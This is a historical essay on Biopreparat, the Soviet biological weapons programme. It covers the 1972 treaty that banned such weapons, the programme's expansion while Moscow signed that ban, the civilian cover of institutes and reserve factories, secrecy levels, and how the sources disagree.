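# Biopreparat: the Soviet biological weapons programme hidden inside civilian biotechnology

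## The treaty, the programme and the sources

Biopreparat was a Soviet association of research institutes, design bureaus and factories. It officially belonged to the country's civilian microbiological industry, and it also made vaccines and antibiotics, but it worked mainly on biological weapons. These weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things make) to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. Soviet diplomats had helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons, and the Soviet Union had signed it before the association took shape in 1973 and 1974. Biopreparat's weapons work ran until at least 1991.

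### Nixon's renunciation and the road to a ban

Before the BWC, the main legal limit on germ warfare was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their development or possession. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, regard it as little more than a promise not to strike first. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all continued their research after the Second World War without breaking it. By 1969 the US military had accepted seven agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce 650 tons a month, according to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*.

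On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He limited American work to defence, meaning immunisation and disease control, and asked the Pentagon to propose a way of disposing of its stocks. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins.

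The formal order behind the speech, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), adds a qualification. It permits research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defenders need it to work out what they must defend against. This is reasonable, since nobody can design a detector or a vaccine without some idea of what it has to stop. But it means that some genuine defensive research will look offensive to outsiders, and that a weapons laboratory can claim that its work is defensive too.

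Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet government at first wanted it to cover chemical weapons too. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* dates the breakthrough to 30 March 1971, when Moscow and its allies dropped that demand. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the disarmament conference in Geneva then worked out a common text. In December the UN General Assembly commended it by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate. China had stayed out of the negotiations and called the result a sham.

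The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 in Washington, London and Moscow, and came into force on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies and receive other countries' ratifications.

### What the treaty forbids, and who checks

Article I of the BWC does not list forbidden germs but bans any biological agent or toxin whose type and amount have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this purpose test, whether a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on the strain, the amount and what its owner wants it for. Article I separately bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile ends.

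A fixed list would have been easier to police, but researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines against them, and a list written in 1971 would have missed anything biologists created later. The purpose test requires a checker to judge intention, but the treaty set up no inspectorate and gave no party a right to visit another's laboratories. Article V commits the parties to consult each other about problems. Article VI allows a state that suspects a breach to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

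Parties therefore had to take each other's word that they were complying. The treaty gave them nine months from its entry into force to destroy whatever they held or divert it to peaceful use. According to the U.S. Department of State, the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president in January 1976 that they had complied. This procedure was more careful than the treaty required, but the government was still vouching for itself. Parties did not even agree to exchange data on their biological activities until 1986.

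Membership has since become nearly universal, with 189 states parties according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's page on the treaty. Grunden and Tuovinen point out that the treaty still has no mandatory verification.

### One plant, two uses

A factory that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle has steel tanks for growing bacteria, machinery for processing the cultures, cold stores, filtered air and staff who know how to work with dangerous microbes. A factory making anthrax for weapons would need much the same things. It would differ in the strain it grew, the amount it made and where the product went, and a visitor could see none of these when the tanks were clean and empty. People call knowledge, equipment or buildings dual use when they serve both civilian and military purposes.

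The example is close to real Soviet history. The military institute at Kirov, which led all Soviet research on biological weapons from the 1950s, also developed an anthrax vaccine for farm animals. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reports that Soviet vets vaccinated 140 million animals in 1960, and that yearly anthrax deaths among livestock fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500. The vaccine work was real. Offensive and defensive projects ran at the same time, often in the same institutions, and an outsider would have learned nothing about one from a truthful account of the other.

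From the late 1950s Soviet planners built civilian microbiological plants that could switch to making weapons agents if war threatened, an arrangement known as mobilisation capacity. Article I covers agents and weapons, so it is also awkward to apply to a plant that makes an ordinary product but has a secret plan to make agents in wartime. That plan is evidence of a hostile purpose, but it is also the easiest thing to hide.

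The treaty also encourages the spread of this equipment. Article X gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of biological materials, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes. It would have been hard to persuade countries that wanted modern medicine to accept any other rule, but this one meant that a state buying fermentation tanks abroad was doing nothing suspicious.

### Biopreparat and the military institutes

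The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before it created Biopreparat. Zilinskas divides this work into two generations. The first began around 1928 and relied on microbes found in nature. By the late 1960s it had military institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, but it was advancing slowly. The second began around 1972, when the leadership decided to use the new techniques of genetic engineering. The General Staff closed the directorate that had run the old programme and put a new one, the 15th Directorate, in charge.

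Biopreparat was the nominally civilian arm of this second generation and answered to the 15th Directorate. Its head was a general with special access to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Davis sees its main purpose as hiding weapons work, which only Defence Ministry establishments had done before, behind a front of biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Biopreparat also had the job of applying the new biology to weapons. The older military institutes continued to operate alongside it, with their own staff and budget.

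Other state bodies also took part. The Ministry of Agriculture ran research on diseases of livestock and crops, the Ministry of Health had a clandestine programme for special operations, including assassinations, and the Academy of Sciences supplied expertise. It is easy to confuse which body owned which site. The Sverdlovsk compound, the source of a fatal anthrax leak in 1979, was a Defence Ministry site where the first scientists had started work in 1949, but Grunden and Tuovinen place it under Biopreparat.

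The main dates are these:

- **April 1972:** The Soviet Union signs the BWC.
- **1973–74:** The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, forms and funds Biopreparat.
- **March 1975:** The BWC enters into force.
- **April 1979:** Anthrax kills more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blame an infected food supply.
- **1989:** Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defects to Britain.
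- **January 1991:** A joint British and American team makes the first foreign visit to Biopreparat sites.
- **December 1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves.
- **1992:** Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admits that the programme existed and orders it to stop. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defects to the United States. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agree on mutual visits to settle the remaining doubts, the start of what became known as the trilateral process.

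### Why the figures disagree

Accounts differ on when Biopreparat was founded. Davis gives both 1973 and 1974. Grunden and Tuovinen give 24 April 1974, the date of order no. 131, which created the association. Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that called for Biopreparat's establishment, and quotes a Russian institute director who dates the first of the governing decrees to 1973. These dates are compatible and probably refer to different steps, from a political decision through a decree and funding to an administrative order. If the 1971 date is right, the leadership ordered Biopreparat's creation before it signed the ban.

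Staff numbers are harder to reconcile. Several accounts put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000. Grunden and Tuovinen put it at more than 30,000, about a third of them scientists and engineers, and estimate that as many as 60,000 people worked in all the Soviet programmes. Davis writes that "the whole system" probably employed at least 50,000 at its height, but then adds another 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's own facilities, bringing the total to 65,000.

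Much of the gap arises because the counts cover different things. The low figures are for Biopreparat alone, while the high ones include the military institutes and, in Grunden and Tuovinen's case, the other ministries. Davis's figure of 50,000 is harder to explain, because it excludes the Defence Ministry but is still well above the usual figure for Biopreparat. Davis may be including institutes in the health and agriculture ministries or the academies, but does not say so. The network also grew over time, so a count for the late 1980s will be higher than one for the 1970s. All of these figures are estimates by outsiders or recollections by insiders, and nobody has published a payroll.

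Site and staff counts are also a weaker measure of how much weapons work went on than they appear. Davis lists 52 Biopreparat sites, and Grunden and Tuovinen list 47 facilities. By Davis's own description, some of the 52 were workshops, garages or cover operations with no microbiology. Davis also writes that civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. This is hard to reconcile with Biopreparat's control, in 1988, of the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. The 15% may be about right for the core research institutes, but it looks too low to hold for every plant in the network. A headcount of 30,000 or more surely includes many people who spent their careers making ordinary medicines.

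### Where the knowledge comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the programme's inner workings comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Some defected and talked to Western governments, while others stayed in Russia and later published memoirs or gave interviews. Other sources include medical studies of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Western intelligence assessments, a few internal Soviet papers that reached outsiders unofficially, and reports by the foreign teams that entered Biopreparat sites from 1991. Comparing the Soviet programme with hidden programmes in other countries helps in judging how unusual it was.

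The testimony describes the laboratories in detail but contains little about decisions. Zilinskas and the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg interviewed many former Biopreparat scientists for their long history of the programme, published in 2012. Even the managers among these scientists had lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership wanted the weapons or how it meant to use them. The scientists had picked up what they knew about these matters from military colleagues, on the job or in relaxed moments, and Zilinskas treats their views on war plans as educated conjecture.

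None of the military officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy and compiled the results in two volumes. According to Zilinskas, neither volume contains the words "biology" or "biological".

The files that could settle these questions are closed. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that all the contemporary documents on the offensive programme remained classified. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, searched the Russian archives for a top-secret 1967 decree on chemical and biological warfare and found only a reference to it in the index of the Central Committee's closed files.

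The military institutes are also closed to outsiders. Yeltsin tried to end the programme in 1992, but the Defence Ministry kept its biological institutes running and their work secret, and the visits Russia had promised to allow never took place. Since Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russian officials have again said that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In 1999 Davis was still asking what had happened to the production plans and the seed cultures for wartime manufacture. When Zilinskas wrote about the subject again in 2016, the military institutes were as secret as in Soviet times.

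## Why Moscow expanded the programme as it signed the ban

Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme while their diplomats were negotiating a treaty to ban such weapons. Zilinskas can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971, a little over three months before the signing. No participant has described the discussion, and the scientists they interviewed had no access to it. This section therefore relies on what those scientists heard from colleagues and on what historians know of how Moscow usually chose its weapons.

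### A stalled programme and a backward science

Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in Biopreparat, told Zilinskas that the older, military-run programme produced so little in the late 1960s that the high command considered ending it. Most of the Defence Ministry's top officials had come to think that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological weapons. No ministry in the defence industry worked on modern biotechnology, so the programme had few supporters there either.

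The programme's supporters could still point to the United States. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000), which Zilinskas quotes, says that the secret decree of August 1967 reviewed the evidence for a large and successful American chemical and biological warfare effort and called for matching Soviet preparations. The United States was making these weapons in 1967, so the belief in an American effort was broadly correct at the time.

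Soviet biology was too far behind to compete with the West. From the 1930s Stalin and then Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state banned the teaching of standard theories of inheritance. Some geneticists continued their work by taking jobs under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes. Lysenko lost official support after 1964, but many laboratory heads from that era kept their posts. In the early 1970s, when Western researchers were learning to cut DNA and join pieces from different organisms, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

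A few Soviet scientists foresaw the advances in genetics. The biochemist Aleksandr Baev later recalled noticing a 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating a set of bacterial genes, and the news that the US Congress had put 10 million dollars into genetics in the 1971 budget. Neither concerned weapons, but Baev took them as signs that his field was about to change and that his country would miss out.

### Ovchinnikov's military case

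The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was the scientist best placed to secure funding for genetics. He had joined the Communist Party in 1962 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, while still in his thirties. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons development. Only the state could provide money on the scale he needed, and he seems to have concluded that it would fund genetics soonest if the research had a military use.

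The defector Vladimir Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy had told him the gist of it. By his account, Ovchinnikov asked for a long commitment and large state resources, and modelled his appeal on a physicist's 1938 memorandum urging Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. That date is hard to believe, since German chemists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, so it and other details may have changed in retelling.

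Other accounts support the core of the story but differ on the details. In lecture slides for CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg attributes the memorandum to four scientists, including Baev, and dates it to 1971. The scientists offered the prospect of advances that older methods of selecting microbes had failed to deliver. Kanatjan Alibekov, who had shortened his name to Alibek by the time he published his memoir *Biohazard* in 1999, writes there that Ovchinnikov approached the Defence Ministry in 1972 and gave private lectures on genetics to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. Alibek was a student at the time and must have learned this later.

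Ovchinnikov reportedly said that if you offered the Central Committee ten medicines, nobody would give you money, but if you offered one weapon, you would get full support. The *Wall Street Journal* printed a variant in 1984, with vaccines and a virus in place of the medicines and the weapon, so the story was circulating well before Pasechnik defected. Zilinskas allows that it may be apocryphal, but the former weapons scientists he interviewed were close to unanimous that Ovchinnikov did the most to win over the leadership. Several added that he had no personal interest in the weapons and wanted the influence and funds they would bring him.

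Ovchinnikov's successor as director of his old institute gave him the same credit in a Russian interview in 2013, but described the goal as "biosecurity". Ovchinnikov himself gave a more innocent account in 1985, telling the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture. This was probably true but incomplete, because the state did pay for civilian biotechnology as well.

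### Smirnov and the generals

A scientist could not push a weapons programme through alone, because the General Staff had the final say on military technology. The programme's main advocate there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov was a physician who had run the Red Army's medical service in the Second World War and served as Stalin's health minister. He had headed the directorate in charge of biological weapons since the 1950s and took over its replacement, the 15th Directorate, when the new programme began.

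Smirnov had to answer colleagues who thought the programme useless, and Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in November 1969 probably made this harder. They could argue that if the Americans had given up these weapons because they had little military value, the Soviet Union had no reason to keep them. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov replied that the Americans were lying and had moved the work from the Defense Department to private companies and university laboratories. No minutes exist to confirm this, and Zilinskas is inferring it from Smirnov's position and from what the programme's scientists later heard.

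Smirnov would have had some published material to show doubters. In November 1970 *Military Review*, a US Army journal for senior officers, led with an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm some populations more than others. An American reader could take it as one doctor's speculation. But a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such an article without official approval, and Soviet officers were likely to assume the same was true in America.

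Zilinskas also cites an article by two retired Soviet generals, who wrote that the United States had long been researching "genetic weapons" and gave Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970 as their source. He believes both articles reached Smirnov. But the generals published theirs in 1977, so it cannot have affected a decision taken by 1971. At most it indicates how Soviet officers had been interpreting American budgets.

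Few people could contradict Smirnov. Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff officer, recalled in the 1990s that Brezhnev took little interest in military questions and left them to the defence minister. Military intelligence, the GRU, habitually gave the General Staff inflated figures on American forces, which helped secure money for new weapons. Compartmentation, the Soviet practice of telling each person only the part of a secret project needed for the job, further reduced the number of people who could challenge him. Biological weapons had a higher secrecy grade than nuclear ones, and probably only a handful of people on the General Staff knew that anyone was considering an expansion.

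Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo left the decision to expand the programme to the General Staff, and that Brezhnev's known approval was enough to discourage objections. Elsewhere in the same study, he writes that the Politburo made the decision. Both accounts may be right if the Politburo endorsed a decision the General Staff had already made.

It is less clear that the military wanted the new programme. Zilinskas suggests that there was probably no opposition to acquiring such weapons. Alibek describes practical-minded generals who preferred weapons that explode and needed persuading. Leitenberg, in the CISSM slides, writes that the Defence Ministry was "not enthused" and partly kept to its old methods. Reluctance seems more likely, because the ministry had considered closing the existing programme a few years before.

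### The belief that American work had gone civilian

The claim that America had hidden its weapons work in civilian laboratories was false but not absurd. The US Army told Congress in a 1977 report that its pre-1969 programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. A Soviet analyst who knew even part of this would have seen that American universities and companies had experience of weapons work, which closing the military sites did not remove. A foreign government also had no practical way to check all 254 organisations for a hidden project.

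The United States tried to show that it had stopped its weapons work. It let American and foreign journalists watch the destruction of its stocks. In August 1972 it received four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, at former weapons laboratories that it was turning over to cancer research. Petrovsky complained at a press conference that the visit had been superficial. Nicholas Wade, who reported on it for *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it. The visit seems unlikely to have impressed a sceptic, since the same rooms would have suited either purpose and the Soviets suspected that the work had moved elsewhere.

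The visit took place four months after the treaty was signed, too late to have influenced the decision to expand. It shows that Soviet officials were publicly unconvinced, but their government had just ordered its own secret programme and so had reason to appear unconvinced.

The KGB, the secret police, taught the same doctrine inside the programme. All the former scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed had to attend briefings where officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union must do the same. Some found these sessions a crude appeal to patriotism. According to the CISSM slides, the briefers never presented any evidence.

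Their superiors may not have believed it. Zilinskas has no doubt that the heads of the KGB and GRU saw enough raw intelligence to know that the American programme had ended. Alibek came to the same view, reasoning that Soviet intelligence was very good and had found nothing solid. This is reasonable, but it is still an inference about what people knew from what they ought to have known. Someone convinced that the Americans had spread the work across hundreds of civilian laboratories could have taken a failed search as a sign that it was well hidden.

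Alibek saw this way of thinking when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. At Pine Bluff, the former production plant in Arkansas, he found a notebook on a dusty floor with entries from 1973. Scientists were using the old bomb-filling building for research related to organ transplants. Alibek was persuaded that weapons production there had ended, but a colonel in the party stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was one. After the group returned, the head of Biopreparat added a summary to its report claiming that the visit had proved the existence of an American weapons programme. By then he needed an American threat to keep his own organisation going, so the summary is poor evidence of what anyone had believed twenty years earlier.

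### False messages from American intelligence

For a time, American agencies told Moscow that the US weapons work continued. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer whom the Americans had recruited. After November 1969, Leitenberg told a congressional committee, they also used a double agent to claim that the United States had kept a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. It is not known whether the agencies sent a final message to correct the earlier ones or simply stopped sending them.

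The messages went out while Soviet leaders were still deciding. Garthoff asked in his article whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas discussed the episode at length in their 2012 history, and the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes them calling it "a horrendous mistake". They thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the book also suggests that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

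Two years later Leitenberg went further, testifying that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists. According to the CISSM slides, no informant had heard of the operation, and it did not appear in any account of the scientists' memorandum or in the available Politburo papers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Central Committee papers he had obtained date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, and the officers who would know what the GRU told the General Staff have never talked. The false messages were certainly not necessary for the expansion, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own motives and Soviet leaders had worried about the American programme since at least 1967. But the messages could have helped Smirnov win an argument against sceptical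 generals, and no available evidence rules that out.

### Fear, institutional interest and advantage

Historians offer three main explanations for the expansion: Soviet leaders feared an American programme, Soviet institutions wanted money and standing, or Moscow saw a chance to get ahead while others disarmed. The first and last require opposite beliefs about whether the Americans were still making weapons, though different people in Moscow may have believed different things.

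One explanation is that Moscow wanted a military advantage. A review of Alibek's memoir in The New York Review of Books describes the treaty as a chance for the Soviet Union to add a monopoly on germ weapons to its other arsenals. The secrecy fits this explanation, because germ weapons can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about them. Zilinskas points out that by hiding the programme, Moscow gave up deterrence but kept the possibility of surprise. He also quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as they built up their forces. The remark was a defence of détente, the easing of relations with the West, and did not mention biology.

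However, the programme's weapons were a strange way to gain an edge over the United States. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems were sprays and small bombs carried by medium-range aircraft, which could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. He found no evidence of a finished missile warhead. According to the CISSM slides, Soviet engineers began developing one in the 1970s, but the project stalled. Planners may have hoped for more than they got, or they may have approved the research without working out how they would use the results.

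Concern about China may also have driven the expansion. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Danilevich recalled that the General Staff held three exercises for the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the scientists Zilinskas interviewed said China was the target because of its large population, though they knew this only at second hand. A general worried about a long land war in Asia might have wanted biological weapons whatever he believed about American laboratories.

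Institutional interest is the explanation with the best evidence. Several insiders described Ovchinnikov's motives in similar terms, and Smirnov had spent almost twenty years in charge of the weapons he was defending. It also explains the timing, because gene-splicing arrived just as the old programme was running out of support. But it cannot explain why Brezhnev and the General Staff agreed to fund the programme. To persuade them, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed an argument that would work on people who did not care about the state of Soviet genetics, and the fear of falling behind the Americans was the obvious one. Alibek thought this fear had become a pretext by the end, but still believed that the programme had begun in "fear and insecurity".

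Most likely, two men with something to gain persuaded a badly informed leadership that it faced a danger, and the prospect of a secret lead made the treaty easier to break. They saw the danger largely in American civilian biology: genetics budgets, university contracts and companies that might not be doing what they claimed. The Soviet Union responded by putting weapons research into nominally civilian institutes, which is close to what Soviet officials were accusing the United States of doing. No document shows that their suspicions gave them the idea. But they had accepted that a large country could hide such a programme in ordinary laboratories years before any Western government had to consider whether the Soviet Union was doing so.

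## How the civilian cover worked

Soviet officials called the prepared civilian explanation for a secret site its "legend". Biopreparat's legend was easy to supply because the country already had a large microbiological industry. The industry's factories, as Zilinskas notes, used well-established methods to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein grown from microbes. Biopreparat did enough civilian work to be a real branch of this industry, and its weapons work could pass as part of it because it used the same kind of fermentation tanks and graduates.

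### Two decrees and two chains of command

The top-secret edict of 1971 that called for Biopreparat also gave biotechnology high priority in military work. In 1974 the government issued another edict, on "Accelerating the Development of Physical-Chemical Biology and Biotechnology" for medicine, agriculture and industry. Zilinskas treats the 1974 edict as a genuine plan for the civilian economy, but it also provided a truthful explanation for much of the activity the secret edict had started. A foreign analyst who noticed new institutes being built, or Soviet buyers asking about laboratory equipment, could attribute most of it to the 1974 edict. It is not known whether the leadership intended this, but Soviet biology was far enough behind to need such a plan anyway.

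On paper, Biopreparat belonged to the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian body that later became a ministry. The army's 15th Directorate funded Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). Smithson has visited 16 of the programme's sites and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists. Yuri Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat in the 1980s, was both a major general and a deputy minister.

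A secret committee, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, oversaw the science. Its name sounded like that of a body that funded research. General Smirnov joined it in 1975. Alibek, who later helped to run it, recalls that it had 25 members from the main scientific organisations and that a government minister chaired it. He also writes that the leadership thought the programme's budget too secret for civilian officials, so a general administered it from a special department inside the state planning committee.

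Other parts of the state had similar arrangements. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences or the agriculture and health ministries. Smithson reports that each ministry had its own offices and planning committees to keep this work separate from its other work. The Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for the programme, so legal disputes at weapons institutes did not have to go before ordinary courts.

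### Officers without uniforms

Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform to work. He carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed, one showing his rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. When he reported for his first posting in 1975, at Omutninsk near Kirov, his new commander rebuked him for arriving in uniform. The guards at the gate there also wore civilian clothes.

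A polite man in a dark suit came to Alibek's medical institute in Siberia to recruit him, and said he worked for "an organization attached to the Council of Ministers". He said the job had something to do with biological defence and told Alibek not to mention the conversation to his teachers or parents. Alibek's letter of assignment gave only a post office box number. This hid the nature of the work, but some of his classmates guessed at once that it was secret, since Soviet defence sites commonly used such numbers.

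The institutes' public names were better camouflage because they were accurate. Zilinskas lists institutes of molecular biology, immunology and applied microbiology among Biopreparat's main sites, and all of them did work that matched their names. Each site also had a product or stated purpose that served as cover. Omutninsk made pesticides and other farm chemicals, and the stated purpose of the military site in Sverdlovsk was research on military hygiene.

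Some of the Ministry of Agriculture's plants stood in the middle of towns, and Alibek believes officials put them there to hide their military connection. As a boy in Alma-Ata, he played in an abandoned factory across the street from his home. Years later, he learned from old reports that the ministry had used it until the early 1960s to make agents against crops and livestock. The reports can establish what the factory made, but Alibek seems to be inferring why it was in a city, and the ministry might have chosen the site because it needed workers and a railway.

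### What each person could know

Staff who needed access to the second-generation programme received what Zilinskas calls an F clearance, which he compares to the American clearances for the most restricted intelligence. Smithson describes four levels within the system:

- New researchers usually arrived with no briefing at all. They had a scientific problem to work on, such as how a particular microbe causes disease, and an instruction not to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories.
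- At the second level, officials told them that their research would help defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme.
- At the third, they learned that the work was offensive and heard about selected projects.
- At the fourth, they learned about specific weapons and some of the links between projects.

Institute staff signed another promise of secrecy at each step. Smithson reports that few people ever knew the full scope of the work in their own institute.

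These levels describe what officials told people, which was often less than people had worked out. Recruits found it odd that scientists could not discuss their work, and they noticed unusual security around nearby buildings. Alibek's intake at Omutninsk signed forms describing top-secret research "for defensive purposes", yet he writes that nobody doubted the real purpose for long. A KGB officer spent five minutes mentioning the treaty and giving the usual warning that the Americans were breaking it. Alibek says no official raised an ethical question with him again. Compartmentation therefore limited how much each employee could reveal, but it did not keep the staff from knowing what their work was for.

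The same rules applied at headquarters, a yellow-brick mansion in Moscow with about 150 staff. The KGB ran the secret files on the third floor. Only Kalinin, Alibek and security personnel could enter, and the building's only copier was kept there. Everyone pretended that the secretaries did not know what Biopreparat did, so the secretaries had to leave the room when a secret paper came in. Staff used codes for microbes and called the Defence Ministry "the Customer" and the KGB officers who collected foreign samples "Capturing Agency One".

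Compartmentation extended to the diplomats who had to deny that the programme existed. According to Alibek, nobody officially briefed the Foreign Ministry staff who answered American complaints. Staff who did not know the truth could deny the accusations sincerely, but Alibek says several guessed it and one told him so. By 1988, Biopreparat had begun writing separate cover stories for foreign visitors.

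### Real medicines and reserve factories

Many Biopreparat sites made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad. The health ministry's anti-plague institutes also had a public role. *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2006) describes a network that grew from a dozen facilities under the tsars to more than 100. The network did work related to biological weapons, but it also responded to natural outbreaks of dangerous diseases, so its institutes had a legitimate reason to keep plague bacteria.

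Mobilisation plants were harder still to recognise, because in peacetime they could be genuine civilian factories. Construction of the Berdsk Chemical Factory, near Novosibirsk in Siberia, began in 1957, and a decree of August 1958 ordered a similar plant at Omutninsk. One task of a Defence Ministry technical bureau was to keep the military sections of such plants ready for wartime use. Biopreparat took over both factories in June 1974, and most of the bureau's key staff moved there the same year.

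Reserve capacity reduced the need for large stocks, which are hard to explain and dangerous to store. Alibek says that in 1988 three colonels from the General Staff asked him how long the plants would need to prepare enough anthrax for a set of missile warheads. He told them ten to fourteen days, which satisfied them because nobody expected a war to start overnight.

The arrangement was clumsy in practice. When Alibek moved to Berdsk in 1976, the plant served mainly as a reserve site for assembling and filling small bombs, and it had no research laboratory for testing them properly. Hundreds of boxes of new equipment, most of it from the United States and Britain, had sat unopened for months because the staff knew how to run an assembly line but not how to set up a laboratory. Alibek and a colleague unpacked the equipment and built the laboratory themselves.

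Omutninsk changed in a similar way. Prisoners from a nearby labour camp worked on new buildings there, including a pilot plant for weapons production that was ready by about 1980. The site's outer ring had offices, Party banners and laboratories for harmless microbes, while dangerous microbes were kept in sealed areas further in. At a reserve plant that only made pesticides, there was little to hide except the war plan. Once Biopreparat added weapons research and high-containment rooms, there was also physical evidence to find.

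### The institute in Leningrad

Vladimir Pasechnik's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations officially worked on vaccines and new ways to protect crops. The Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik (2001) says the institute's actual task was to develop equipment and production methods for weapons. Biopreparat also assigned it to study cruise missiles as a means of delivery.

An outsider would have had little reason to doubt the official description. Machinery for processing microbes has obvious uses in the drug industry, and a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment invited the director to Paris. According to Alibek, rules forbade highly dangerous microbes inside the city limits, so the institute concentrated on processes and machines. Samples from its benches would probably have revealed nothing incriminating.

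How much a junior employee knew must have depended on the project. Under the rules Smithson describes, a new researcher would have had a narrow technical problem and orders not to discuss it with colleagues next door. Someone improving a machine could have believed for years that it was for making medicines. Anyone on the missile study would have found a medical purpose much harder to believe, even though the assignment referred only to a "fast-flying, low-altitude moving object", because vaccines don't require such an object.

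According to his Guardian obituary, Pasechnik thought he was creating a first-rate centre for basic research and understood the truth only once the laboratory was running. The obituary probably follows his own version, and he had reason to say he was deceived. But the account fits what Smithson heard about how the programme drew in scientists, and a director who has just been given a building and a budget has good reasons not to ask too many questions.

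When he defected in 1989, Pasechnik knew what his own institute did and what Biopreparat was for, but he did not know everything. Alibek and his colleagues consoled themselves that Pasechnik had taken no personal part in producing weapons and that much of what he could tell the British would be hearsay. This did not help them much, because every director knew the most damaging secret, that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation.

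Biopreparat's managers quickly decided to destroy everything at the institute connected with weapons and make it civilian "in fact as well as in name". They evidently thought that enough would remain for the institute to go on working. Pasechnik's trip to Paris, which Alibek had approved, had also depended on the cover, because he went as the head of a civilian institute to look at fermenters.

### How much of the work was civilian

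Estimates of the civilian share vary widely, and Davis's is the lowest, at most about 15% at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that about half the staff worked on new weapons and half on "cures and antidotes", and that the organisation ran most Soviet biotechnological production by the 1980s. Rimmington (2021), in the introduction to a history of Biopreparat, counts 30,000 to 40,000 staff, five major research institutes with a military focus and five dual-use production plants. By 1988, the network had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's supply of essential medicines.

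Smithson writes that roughly 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff were part of the weapons programme. This seems to favour Davis, since it leaves at most a quarter of Rimmington's total for everything else. But Smithson relies partly on Alibek, who gives the same figure and may have counted everyone on the payroll.

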